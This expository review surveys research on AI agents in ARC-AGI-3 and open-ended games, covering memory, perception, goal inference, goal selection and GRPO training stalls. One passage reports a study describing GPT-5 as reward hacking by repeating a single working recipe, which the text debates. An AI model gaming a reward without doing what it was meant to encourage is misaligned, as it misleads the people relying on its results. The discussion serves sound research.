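OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems that OpenAI found in the official harness while investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. If it had worked out what a tile did and planned to use it twice, it might have had to work out the tile's effect again before the second use.

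The second problem was rolling truncation, in which the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. People in the think-aloud study took about 130 actions per completed level, so a record with one screen per action wouldn't have fit.

OpenAI kept the private reasoning in the conversation and replaced truncation with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It also needed less reasoning per move because it could build on its earlier conclusions. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had completed more than the first.

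OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, and it has an interest in showing that its models do better with its own software. However, ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested Astra in both of its harnesses. The score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort, and from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". There should be little private reasoning to keep at the "none" setting, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

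Much of the early failure could therefore be fixed without telling the models the goal, although better memory may have worked partly by helping them infer it.

### Perception

The official harness sends each screen as a grid of numbers, which makes it hard to see shapes and walls. Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that this was the main obstacle. He tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February 2026, on the first level of ls20 under four conditions. People need about 10 actions to complete the level.

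| What the model had | Actions |
|---|---|
| A grid of numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| An image | 12–24 |
| An image and a description of the screen's structure | 12 |
| The same, and the ability to write and run code | 6 |

This was a single trial on a single level, so it's an illustration rather than a measurement. The switch from numbers to an image was the only step that changed just how the screen was presented. The description did some of the model's analysis for it, and the code gave it a way to search for a route.

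On a harder level of ls20, the model used up all its actions when it had only screenshots. When Banwait added an "oracle briefing" that explained what the objects were for, how the game worked and how its parts were related, the model finished in 6 actions. Banwait concludes that the model could already plan and had failed because it misperceived the level. But the briefing explained the objects' roles and the mechanics together, and explaining the roles may well identify the goal, so the result fits a failure of world modelling or goal inference just as well.

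Results from Banwait's own agent, Sarbloh, suggest that perception matters less over a whole set of games, and that reading a screen accurately isn't enough to know what the objects do. Sarbloh uses an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and a program that analyses each screen. The program reports as fact what it can calculate, such as which places the player can reach. It labels anything else as a guess and suggests an action to test it. On 23 games that Banwait hadn't used to develop it, the program read every screen correctly but identified the object under the player's control in only 6 of the 14 keyboard games.

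Sarbloh scored 59.4% on the public games without these descriptions and 63.5% with them. Other settings may have differed between the two runs, so even the four-point gain may not be due to perception. The agent could write code in both runs, which gave it another way to analyse the screen.

In the run without descriptions, 72% of the lost points came from levels Sarbloh never completed. On the levels where it got stuck, it restated its goal a median of 8 times, compared with once on the levels it completed. Banwait attributes these failures to perception, but an agent that keeps changing its mind about the goal may be having trouble inferring it.

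Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested perception more cleanly in *Witness*. They built puzzle games in which the agent draws a path across a grid and must discover which paths the game accepts. They ran the same 17 games with two versions of the board, a text map with a legend and a raw 64 by 64 grid, and left the rest of the harness unchanged. The scores use nearly the same formula as ARC-AGI-3 and cover the first five levels.

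| Model | Text map | Raw grid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 | 1.0 |

Three of the models lost more than half their score when given the raw grid, but Opus 5 scored almost the same. So poor perception probably held back many of the early models in ARC-AGI-3, but Opus 5 still failed most of these levels even when it could read the board well.

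*DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games with hidden rules, includes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This also suggests that perception held agents back, but converting the games to text changed some of the puzzles' logic, which is partly spatial.

### Seeing an effect without understanding the game

ARC Prize studied replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why the models failed. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out what the action was for.

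In cd82, for example, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a picture in the top left corner. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had identified which action turned the container and which applied the paint, but it never combined them into a plan, and it scored zero. ARC Prize classes this as a faulty world model, but Opus 4.7 may also have failed to identify the picture as a target. Stating the win condition would distinguish these explanations.

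Passing one level didn't always help a model on the next. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level with a false theory that misled it on the second. In ar25, it correctly understood the first level as a puzzle about mirrored movement. On the second level, it discovered after 227 actions that it could move the mirror's axis, but then invented rules about punching holes and scored 0.15% on the game. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the goal, and a model with a correct theory may still abandon it on the next level.

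Memory may again explain some of this. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 kept returning to old ideas about what kind of game it was playing, as you would expect from a model that can't see its earlier reasoning. This analysis prompted OpenAI to examine the harness.

### Writing the game as a program

In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve both world modelling and planning. In their harness, the agent writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next screen, and whether the level ends, from the current screen and an action. The harness replays all the recorded actions through the program and lists the wrong predictions so the agent can correct the program.

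The agent can then use the program to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a chosen target, without using any actions in the game. When the agent carries out the plan, the harness compares each result with the prediction and cancels the remaining actions at the first mismatch. On the third level of ls20, for example, the program predicted that the carried symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. The program then matched 138 of the 139 recorded actions, and it matched all 139 after the agent added a rule for the tile that changes colours.

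Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with Claude Code and Codex, the standard coding harnesses for these models, which also let the agent keep notes and run code. These are the scores on the 25 public games:

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

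Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% in the official harness to 38.3% with a better memory, 62.3% in Codex and 96.7% in Schema, even though Sol was never told the goal.

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which mattered, testing Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without the check against past observations | 62.3% |
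| Without the planning tools | 59.2% |
| With the theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| Without the check on each action of a plan | 52.4% |

Every removal lowered the score by at least 10 points. With only ten games, one game can shift the average by up to 10 points, so the order of the four reduced versions is uncertain.

The fifth level of ls20 comes closest to isolating the effect of planning. The version without planning tools entered the level with a program that correctly predicted all 252 actions in its record. But it had to work out its routes by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version. On the second level of ls20, an agent without the check on each action assumed that it could refuel at the same station twice. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

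These experiments show that better modelling and planning help, but they don't separate either from goal inference. The program has to predict when a level ends, so an agent that improves its program may also improve its theory of the goal.

### Searching without a goal

The mapping program from Rudakov's team solved more than half of the preview levels without forming any hypothesis about the goal, so an agent can complete many levels without identifying the goal.

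Rudakov and colleagues started with random play, which solved 3 levels across the three public games, and built the program up from there. When it clicked on whole objects instead of single pixels, it solved 5 levels of vc33 and 2 of ft09. In as66, a version that preferred untested actions but had no map solved 4 levels, and the full version with the map solved 7. These additions are simple forms of perception and memory, and they helped a program that could not have used a stated goal.

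But this kind of search is slow, and it failed from the third level of ls20 and the sixth level of ft09 onward. An agent that doesn't know the goal mainly takes extra actions on small levels, but on large ones it needs some idea of what it is trying to reach and a model of the game that it can use to get there.

### How often do agents guess the goal?

Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Twin* that the goal is harder to infer than the rules. Twin is a harness much like Schema, but its program has two separate parts, one that predicts the next screen and one that recognises a win. The agent can test the first part with every action, but it can confirm the second only by completing a level.

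When Twin has no goal, the harness searches the program for reachable screens that look like progress, such as one where a colour has disappeared. The agent turns the most promising screen into a candidate win condition and plans a route to it. If the agent reaches that exact screen and the level continues, the harness rules the candidate out.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Twin completed 179 of the 183 public levels and scored 93.3%, compared with 61.1% for the same model in Codex. Its first candidate for the goal was right on 156 of the levels it completed, or 87%. When the agent took an action it hadn't yet tried in that situation, its program predicted the exact result 79% of the time. By these measures, the goal was easier to get right than the rules. However, the agent discovers a wrong prediction after one action, while a wrong goal can waste an entire plan. In the game sp80, Twin's predictions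 were 92.3% accurate, but it couldn't work out the goal of the sixth level.

The 87% figure probably makes guessing a goal from nothing look easier than it is. On most levels, Twin had already won an earlier level of the same game and kept its program from that level. Its first candidate was wrong on 23 levels. Since there are 25 games, nearly all of those failures could have been on first levels, where the agent had never seen a win. The count also leaves out the levels that Twin didn't complete.

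### Stating the goal and changing nothing else

No published experiment appears to have given agents the win conditions of ARC-AGI-3 games while keeping everything else the same. The nearest test again comes from Ning and colleagues, who gave models a "rule card" for each of eight path-drawing games, with the win condition, the mechanics and what each button did. A control prompt of the same length explained the buttons and gave general advice but left out the game's rules. Each model played the first five levels of every game five times.

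| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

The rule card raised Opus 5's score by 34 points over the control prompt, and the model completed all five levels in all 40 runs. Not knowing the rules was clearly its main problem in these games. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, gained only one point, well within the variation between runs. As with the hint booklets for text adventures, the information helped only a model that could act on it. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to beat one of the games in *DiG-bench* even with the true rules.

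The card revealed both the win condition and the mechanics, but the two are closely related in these games. The agent already knows that it has to draw a path from a start to an end, and both prompts explain the buttons, so the card mainly adds what a winning path must look like. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that a hidden win condition can hold back a strong model. It's weaker evidence about ARC-AGI-3, where the agent also has to learn how objects move and change, and isn't told that there is an endpoint to reach.

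A direct test would run each ARC-AGI-3 game with four prompts that give the win condition, the mechanics, both or neither. In ls20, the win condition would be that the carried symbol matches the target and reaches it. The mechanics would include which tiles change the symbol and how. All four prompts would have to be the same length and identify the same objects. Otherwise, mentioning a "carried symbol" would help the agent interpret the screen as well as find the goal.

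The test would need several runs per game and models with room to improve, such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, because GPT-6 Astra already scores up to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. If telling agents only the win condition helped almost as much as telling them both the win condition and the mechanics, the missing goal was the main obstacle. If telling them only the mechanics helped almost as much as telling them both, the main obstacle was world modelling. If either one alone helped little but both together helped a lot, that would mean the agents needed both to make use of either.

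Researchers could also run the test with both the old and new memory settings. If stating the goal helped Sol much more with the old settings, better memory probably raised its score partly by helping it infer the goal. They should report results for first levels separately, because an agent that has completed a level has already seen an example of a win.

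## Can agents choose useful intermediate goals for themselves?

Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, many open-ended tasks have no win condition. An agent told to explore a world, or to build the largest factory it can, has to decide for itself what to do first.

To choose useful intermediate goals, an agent has to propose goals, judge which one is worth pursuing now, and notice when it has reached it. In the house, an agent could fail at any of these steps. It might never think of looking for a key, might look for it before finding the lantern, or might keep searching after picking it up.

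### Proposing goals

A language model can propose goals for a separate system that learns by trial and error. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tried this with a method called ELLM in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. Their learner was a neural network that played Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or placing a table, but the learner got no reward from the game for them.

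The language model Codex received a description of the scene and a list of possible verbs, then suggested what the learner could do next. The software dropped any suggestion the learner had already carried out in that attempt. It compared the rest with a description of what the learner had just done, and gave a reward if any of them was close enough in meaning.

With Codex's goals, the learner unlocked about 6 achievements per attempt, compared with fewer than 3 for methods that reward anything new. When Du and colleagues used their own list of valid goals and gave exact rewards, it unlocked about 9. Codex's goals therefore closed at least half the gap between novelty-seeking and goals written by people, and some of the remaining gap may come from the inexact rewards.

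About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Another 14% didn't fit the situation, 16% went against common sense, and 5% were impossible in the game. Codex also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone, so the learner had no reward to guide it towards making one. Codex is long obsolete, and a current model would be much less likely to omit the pickaxe.

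Telling the learner what Codex had suggested made no significant difference at this stage. The suggestions helped mainly through the reward.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, used GPT-4 both to choose goals and to pursue them. Their agent, Voyager, plays Minecraft by writing programs that control a character. Its only overall aim is to discover as many different things as possible, and it works in a loop:

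1. GPT-4 receives the overall aim, the character's inventory and surroundings, and lists of the tasks that the agent has completed or failed. It proposes one new task, such as mining three logs.
2. The harness finds the five most relevant programs in a library of skills, and GPT-4 writes a program for the new task.
3. The harness runs the program and returns any errors and messages, for example that the character needs two more planks to make a stick.
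4. A separate GPT-4 query checks whether the character has completed the task. If not, it suggests a correction, and GPT-4 rewrites the program.
5. If the task is complete, the harness adds the program to the library. If four versions have failed, the agent gives up for now. Either way, the loop starts again with a new task.

In 160 rounds of programming, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best of the other agents tested.

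A comparison with Reflexion, an agent that reviews its mistakes before trying again, comes closest to showing what the proposed tasks contributed. Wang and colleagues gave Reflexion the same feedback and the same kind of check, but only a broad instruction to explore and get as many items as possible. Reflexion made no wooden tools in three runs. Voyager without its skill library made one in all three runs, after an average of seven rounds. The main difference was that Voyager had GPT-4 choose a specific task. GPT-4 evidently had enough knowledge of Minecraft to choose good tasks, but it made little use of that knowledge until the harness prompted it to name one.

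People still supplied the standards for a good goal. Voyager's prompt specifies tasks that are new, interesting and not too hard, and GPT-4 had been trained on a lot of writing about Minecraft. In TextCraft, GPT-5's subgoals worked almost as well as hand-written ones, but it had the help of 50 example solutions to divide up.

### Noticing that a goal has been reached

A goal that a model has just made up doesn't come with a test, so it isn't yet a milestone. ELLM checked for success by comparing texts, which sometimes rewarded the wrong things. Nearly a third of the goals it rewarded went against common sense, about twice the proportion among the goals suggested. One possible reason is that pointless goals were often easy to reach.

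ELLM also relied on the game's software for accurate descriptions of what the learner had done. When Du and colleagues used a trained captioning model instead, the learner often received rewards for things it hadn't achieved. Performance dropped but remained fairly good, so a learner can tolerate some false rewards.

Without its check, Voyager's item count fell by 73%, from 63 to about 17. Part of this loss came from wasted time, because the agent spent four rounds on every task even if its first program had worked. It also could not reliably tell which programs were worth keeping.

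The check sometimes made mistakes, such as not treating string in the inventory as evidence that the character had killed a spider. It also limited which goals Voyager could choose. GPT-4 couldn't see the screen and judged success from a written list of the character's possessions and condition, so the prompt ruled out all building, placing, planting and trading tasks. When people took over the checking and described what they saw, Voyager could build a house.

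AutoGPT, another agent in the comparison, used a much weaker test. It divided the broad aim into subgoals and counted each one as complete if its program ran without an error, even if the program achieved nothing. AutoGPT took an average of 92 rounds to make a wooden tool, compared with 6 for the full version of Voyager. The two agents differed in several other ways, so the weak test explains only part of the gap.

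### Choosing the right goal for the moment

Wang and colleagues tested the value of well-chosen goals in Voyager by replacing each task GPT-4 proposed with the task of obtaining an item drawn at random from a list of 101. They left the rest of Voyager unchanged. The number of items the agent obtained fell by 93%, from 63 to four or five.

Voyager had previously obtained every item on the list, so all the random goals were possible, but most came at the wrong time. A character with no tools can't mine a diamond, and an agent that gives up after four programs won't complete all the steps needed first. A random draw could also waste rounds on something the character already had. The result shows that the order of goals matters a great deal, but random choice is a weak baseline.

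The researchers also tried a list of ten tasks written by a person, which led from mining wood to mining a diamond. Voyager discovered more items when GPT-4 chose the tasks, but the comparison was unfair to the human's list, which aimed at a diamond while the score counted how many different items Voyager found. Completing all ten tasks requires only about a dozen kinds of item. With GPT-4 choosing the tasks, Voyager made a diamond tool in only one of three runs.

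In Voyager, GPT-4 sometimes chose impossible goals, such as crafting a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game. The agent spends at most four rounds on an impossible goal before moving on.

A more recent method makes the choice between goals explicit by giving each one a priority. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, worked mainly with Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write a program that reads a description of the scene and returns three goals with their priorities. The learner receives these goals as part of its input. Every two million steps, the language model adjusts the priorities based on what the learner has achieved.

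A second model, DeepSeek-V3, decides which of the game's 17 actions could help with each goal. If the goal is to make a stone pickaxe, for example, the software blocks every action except moving around and making the pickaxe. The blocking starts loose, becomes strict 40% of the way through training, and is turned off for the last fifth so that the learner can depart from DeepSeek-V3's choices where they are bad.

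The table shows results after five million steps. The score combines the success rates for all 22 achievements and gives extra weight to rare ones. Depth is how far the player got along the longest chain of achievements, which has eight levels and ends with collecting a diamond.

| Player | Score | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 8 |
| Weighted goals and blocked actions | 33.8% | 8 |
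| AdaRefiner, which improves its suggestions using feedback from the learner | 28.5% | 7 |
| ELLM | 28.4% | 6 |
| The same learning algorithm without a language model | 24.8% | 6 |

The learner with weighted goals first collected a diamond after about 3.7 million steps, while the other three learners never did within five million.

Removing the priorities lowered the score more than removing the blocking. After ten million steps, the full method scored 43.9%, compared with 40.0% without blocked actions and 35.3% without priorities. In the version without priorities, the program didn't set the diamond as a goal until after nine million steps. The full version gave it a small weight much earlier, which may have encouraged the learner to start exploring in that direction. A third variant, which kept the blocking strict throughout, did about as well as the full method at five million steps but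 scored only 38.5% at ten million, so following the language model's goals strictly helped at first but later limited the learner.

These results provide little evidence about whether a language model can discover goals. The prompt for the goal-writing program listed all 22 achievements and what each tool requires, so the model only had to decide which to pursue and when. The comparison with ELLM and AdaRefiner is also uneven, because Qi and colleagues limited both to one query every 200 steps to save time and money. In this fast simulator, the algorithm without a language model could run about seven times as many steps in the same time, and a comparison at equal steps leaves out this advantage.

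### Deciding when to move on

A well-timed goal stops being useful once the agent has nothing more to learn from it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied how people and models choose what to try next when nobody gives them a goal.

The task was a game about brewing potions. Players chose one of six potions, then picked two or four ingredients in order. The flask filled if the recipe was right and stayed empty otherwise. Some recipes contained clues to others. After 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, players could choose any potion for 144 rounds. They then took a surprise test on all six recipes.

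The researchers compared 175 people with five models, each run 50 times. One model, Centaur, had extra training on psychology experiments to make it imitate human behaviour.

| Player | Correct recipes during free choice | Correct recipes in the surprise test | Chose the same potion as in the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 87% | 22% | 93% |
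| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept repeating it, and in at least half its runs it chose the same potion in all 144 rounds. This gave it the best score during free choice, but its median test score was 17%, or one potion in six. People failed more often during free choice because they kept trying potions they hadn't mastered, but they finished knowing the game much better.

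Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, always the first on the list, but usually didn't find the recipe. When the researchers replaced potions and ingredients with acrobatic moves, the model's success rate during free choice rose from 7% to 45%, although it still rarely changed goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored about as widely as people and learned nearly every recipe, so even in 2025 not all language models explored narrowly.

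Whether GPT-5 made a mistake depends on what the game was for. The prompt didn't ask players to learn all the recipes or mention a test, and a player who wants full flasks has no reason to abandon a recipe that works. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a system collects a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. That label seems harsh when nobody had told the model what to do. But people learned the other recipes without being given a reason either. An agent that explores only when asked will miss things that turn out to be useful later.

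Longer reasoning made little difference. When the prompt told GPT-5 to think step by step, its test score rose to 32%, but it repeated its previous choice even more often. GPT-5.4, a newer model, played the original version of the game through a web browser, as people had. It scored 18% on the test and tended to repeat both potions and recipes whether or not they worked.

A second game tested whether players would give up a goal that had become a poor choice. They filled nets with crabs, fish or octopuses, and the number of each animal available changed over time. Switching to another animal meant losing the animals already in the net. People tended to persist for too long, and GPT-5 was worse, filling an average of 36.7 nets compared with 38.6 for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted slightly less than people and filled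 39.0 nets, although its training data may have included the original study's public data.

### Set tasks and open play in Factorio

In the potion game, players at least had a list of six goals. Factorio, a game about building automated factories, offers far more possibilities. Players mine ore, smelt it into metal and connect machines that turn the metal into more complex products. They can also do research to unlock better machines.

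*Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tested six language models that played the game Factorio by writing programs. In the set tasks, the agent had to build a factory that produced a particular item at a required rate. In open play, it had 5,000 steps and was told only to build the largest factory possible. Its score was the total value of everything it produced.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in both the set tasks and open play, completing 21.9% of its task attempts and reaching a median open-play score of about 293,000. It was the only model that consistently put resources into research. Around step 3,000, it unlocked electric mining drills, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Research uses up resources before it brings any benefit, so this was a useful intermediate goal that a short-sighted agent would have skipped.

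The other models often chose poor goals. Gemini 2.0 Flash made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over about 100 steps. It and DeepSeek-V3 could both build simple automated factories when a task called for one, but they rarely tried in open play. DeepSeek-V3 scored 15.1% on the set tasks, close to GPT-4o's 16.6%, but produced fewer complex items in open play than that score would suggest.

Hopkins and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in setting goals. The evidence only partly supports them, because open play was also harder in other ways. Agents started the set tasks with all the machines they needed and all research unlocked, but started open play with nothing. An agent might therefore have avoided building a factory because it couldn't get the parts. A fairer test would start two groups of agents in the same empty world and give only one group a list of aims, such as automating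 iron production and then researching electric drills.

Reaching many milestones didn't guarantee a high score. Llama 3.3 70B reached 26 milestones, such as making a type of item for the first time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 28, but Claude's production score was more than five times as high. Llama hadn't built the production lines to make items in quantity. An agent that aims only for novelty, as Voyager did, could have the same problem in a game that rewards quantity.

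Besides choosing poor goals, agents placed machines too close together, broke parts of the factory that already worked, and got stuck on errors. In one run, GPT-4o misused the same command for 78 steps in a row, despite getting the same error message each time.

A later release of the Factorio Learning Environment included results for the strongest models of September 2025, among them Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Models completed some of the harder half of the set tasks for the first time. But on complex tasks, many agents met the target by carrying materials by hand and storing them in chests instead of automating the whole process. That can be enough for a fixed quota, but it would soon limit an agent trying to build the largest possible factory. The release covered only set tasks, and nobody appears to have published open-play scores for these or newer models.

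## Why does training stall when every attempt fails?

If every rollout of a task scores zero, a training algorithm that uses only the final score can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and the usual training method learns nothing from any of them. The agent itself has much more information. When it fails in Factorio, for example, it can read the error message and try something else.

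### How group-relative training works

That method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Some older methods train a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a task, so that the algorithm can tell whether a result is better than expected. GRPO does without the second network, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and compares each rollout with other rollouts of the same task. The model attempts the task several times, a verifier scores each rollout, and rollout *i* receives an advantage of

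*A_i* = (*r_i* − *r̄*) / σ

where *r_i* is its reward, *r̄* is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in rollouts with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat what it did in rollouts with a negative one.

Suppose a model plays the house eight times and opens the chest once. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantage is 2.65 for the successful rollout and −0.38 for each failure. If the model fails all eight times, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (The algorithm adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The eight rollouts then provide no signal for changing the weights.

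The same thing happens if all eight rollouts succeed, but then the model has little left to learn. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the problem in agents that call tools. The problem is easy to miss because the usual measures of training can look stable even when the updates no longer have any effect, according to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026).

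### How often a group contains a success

If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts fails entirely with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*, the formula that *I-SDPO* (2026) uses. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Groups with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the trainer has to run about 125 groups of eight rollouts, or 1,000 rollouts in total, to get one group that the model can learn from. Larger groups would each be more likely to include a success, but the trainer would still need about 1,000 rollouts per success.

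Suppose the same agent reaches a halfway milestone in 20% of its rollouts. About 83% of groups would contain at least one rollout that reached it, roughly 100 times as many as contain a complete success. With only a final reward, GRPO can't use this partial progress, because a rollout that got halfway scores the same as one that made no progress.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between a model's performance at various points in training and the share of problems on which every rollout failed. That doesn't prove that these failures cause poor performance, since a weaker model would fail more often anyway.

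DAPO, a variant of GRPO, detects groups of attempts with identical scores and samples again, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't help the model with tasks that it always fails. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the other scores in the group. When every attempt fails, the update then makes all of those attempts less likely, which on average makes success slightly more likely. But the size of this effect depends on how much a small change in the weights would raise the success rate, which is usually very little when success is almost impossible.

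### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If the model can learn only from groups of attempts that contain a success, training may do little more than reinforce what the model could already do occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether training can also teach it to do anything new.

The main sceptical paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compares trained models with the base models they started from on pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, one base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

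Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the earlier result. They concluded that training makes the model more likely to produce solutions it already had, while some rarer solutions disappear. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new ones.

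Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a case where training did give a model a new ability. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and had models write solutions in an invented programming language. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of the puzzles in one family within 128 attempts, and plain GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only complete solutions. The researchers then rewarded partial progress for a while before going back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles, then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

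These findings may both be right, because they come from tasks of different difficulty. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Further training with GRPO on problems of these lengths raised the share solved in one attempt but not the share solved within 128. When they instead used GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, the share of longer problems solved within 128 attempts rose by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard.

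Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent to look up answers to questions such as the nationality of a film's director, which requires identifying the director first. Given 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 and the base model solved 77. They differed on only six questions, five of which the trained agent solved, so the gap could easily be chance. With a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse than the base model.

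Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide stronger evidence in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model on rules for replacing strings of letters, then gave it problems that were too long to solve one rule at a time within its output limit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing within 1,024 attempts. After GRPO with only a final reward, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one step. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can replace "bae" directly with "a".

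Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. After training, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify step by step. It had rarely solved any before training, even with 64 times as many attempts. In the letter task, 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time, which probably kept training from stalling.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their base models on mathematics and physics problems. Yang divided each model's improvement on a single attempt into three parts: finishing before the length limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved,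 and 3.5% of these apparent gains, or about five problems, held up.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. After training, a model correctly answered 29 grade-school problems that it had previously got wrong, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

Much of the sceptical evidence comes from mathematics, which is common in base models' training data, while the clearest new abilities appear in invented tasks. The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. A model that gets each of 40 steps right 70% of the time needs about 1.6 million attempts to get them all right. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it needs about 68 attempts. In a test with 1,000 attempts, this would look like a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable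 at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument.

Finding an entirely different approach seems harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), trained models stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways. With further training, the models taught only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% on harder problems, while the model taught both could learn which to use.

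### Ordering tasks from easy to hard

A trainer can avoid many groups in which every attempt fails by choosing tasks that the model sometimes solves. Zhang and colleagues recommend tasks that the model fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many attempts. As the model improves, the trainer tests it again and moves on to harder tasks.

An easier task helps only if it teaches something that the harder one requires. Sun and colleagues tried two training routes to *Manufactoria* puzzles that Qwen3-4B couldn't solve, in which a robot's tape must contain a particular sequence of colours. Both routes began with the same basic puzzles, then moved to different intermediate sets of about equal difficulty. When the intermediate puzzles required recognising colour patterns, the model went on to solve nearly all of the target puzzles. When they required treating the colours as digits and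 comparing numbers, its success rate on the target puzzles stayed low.

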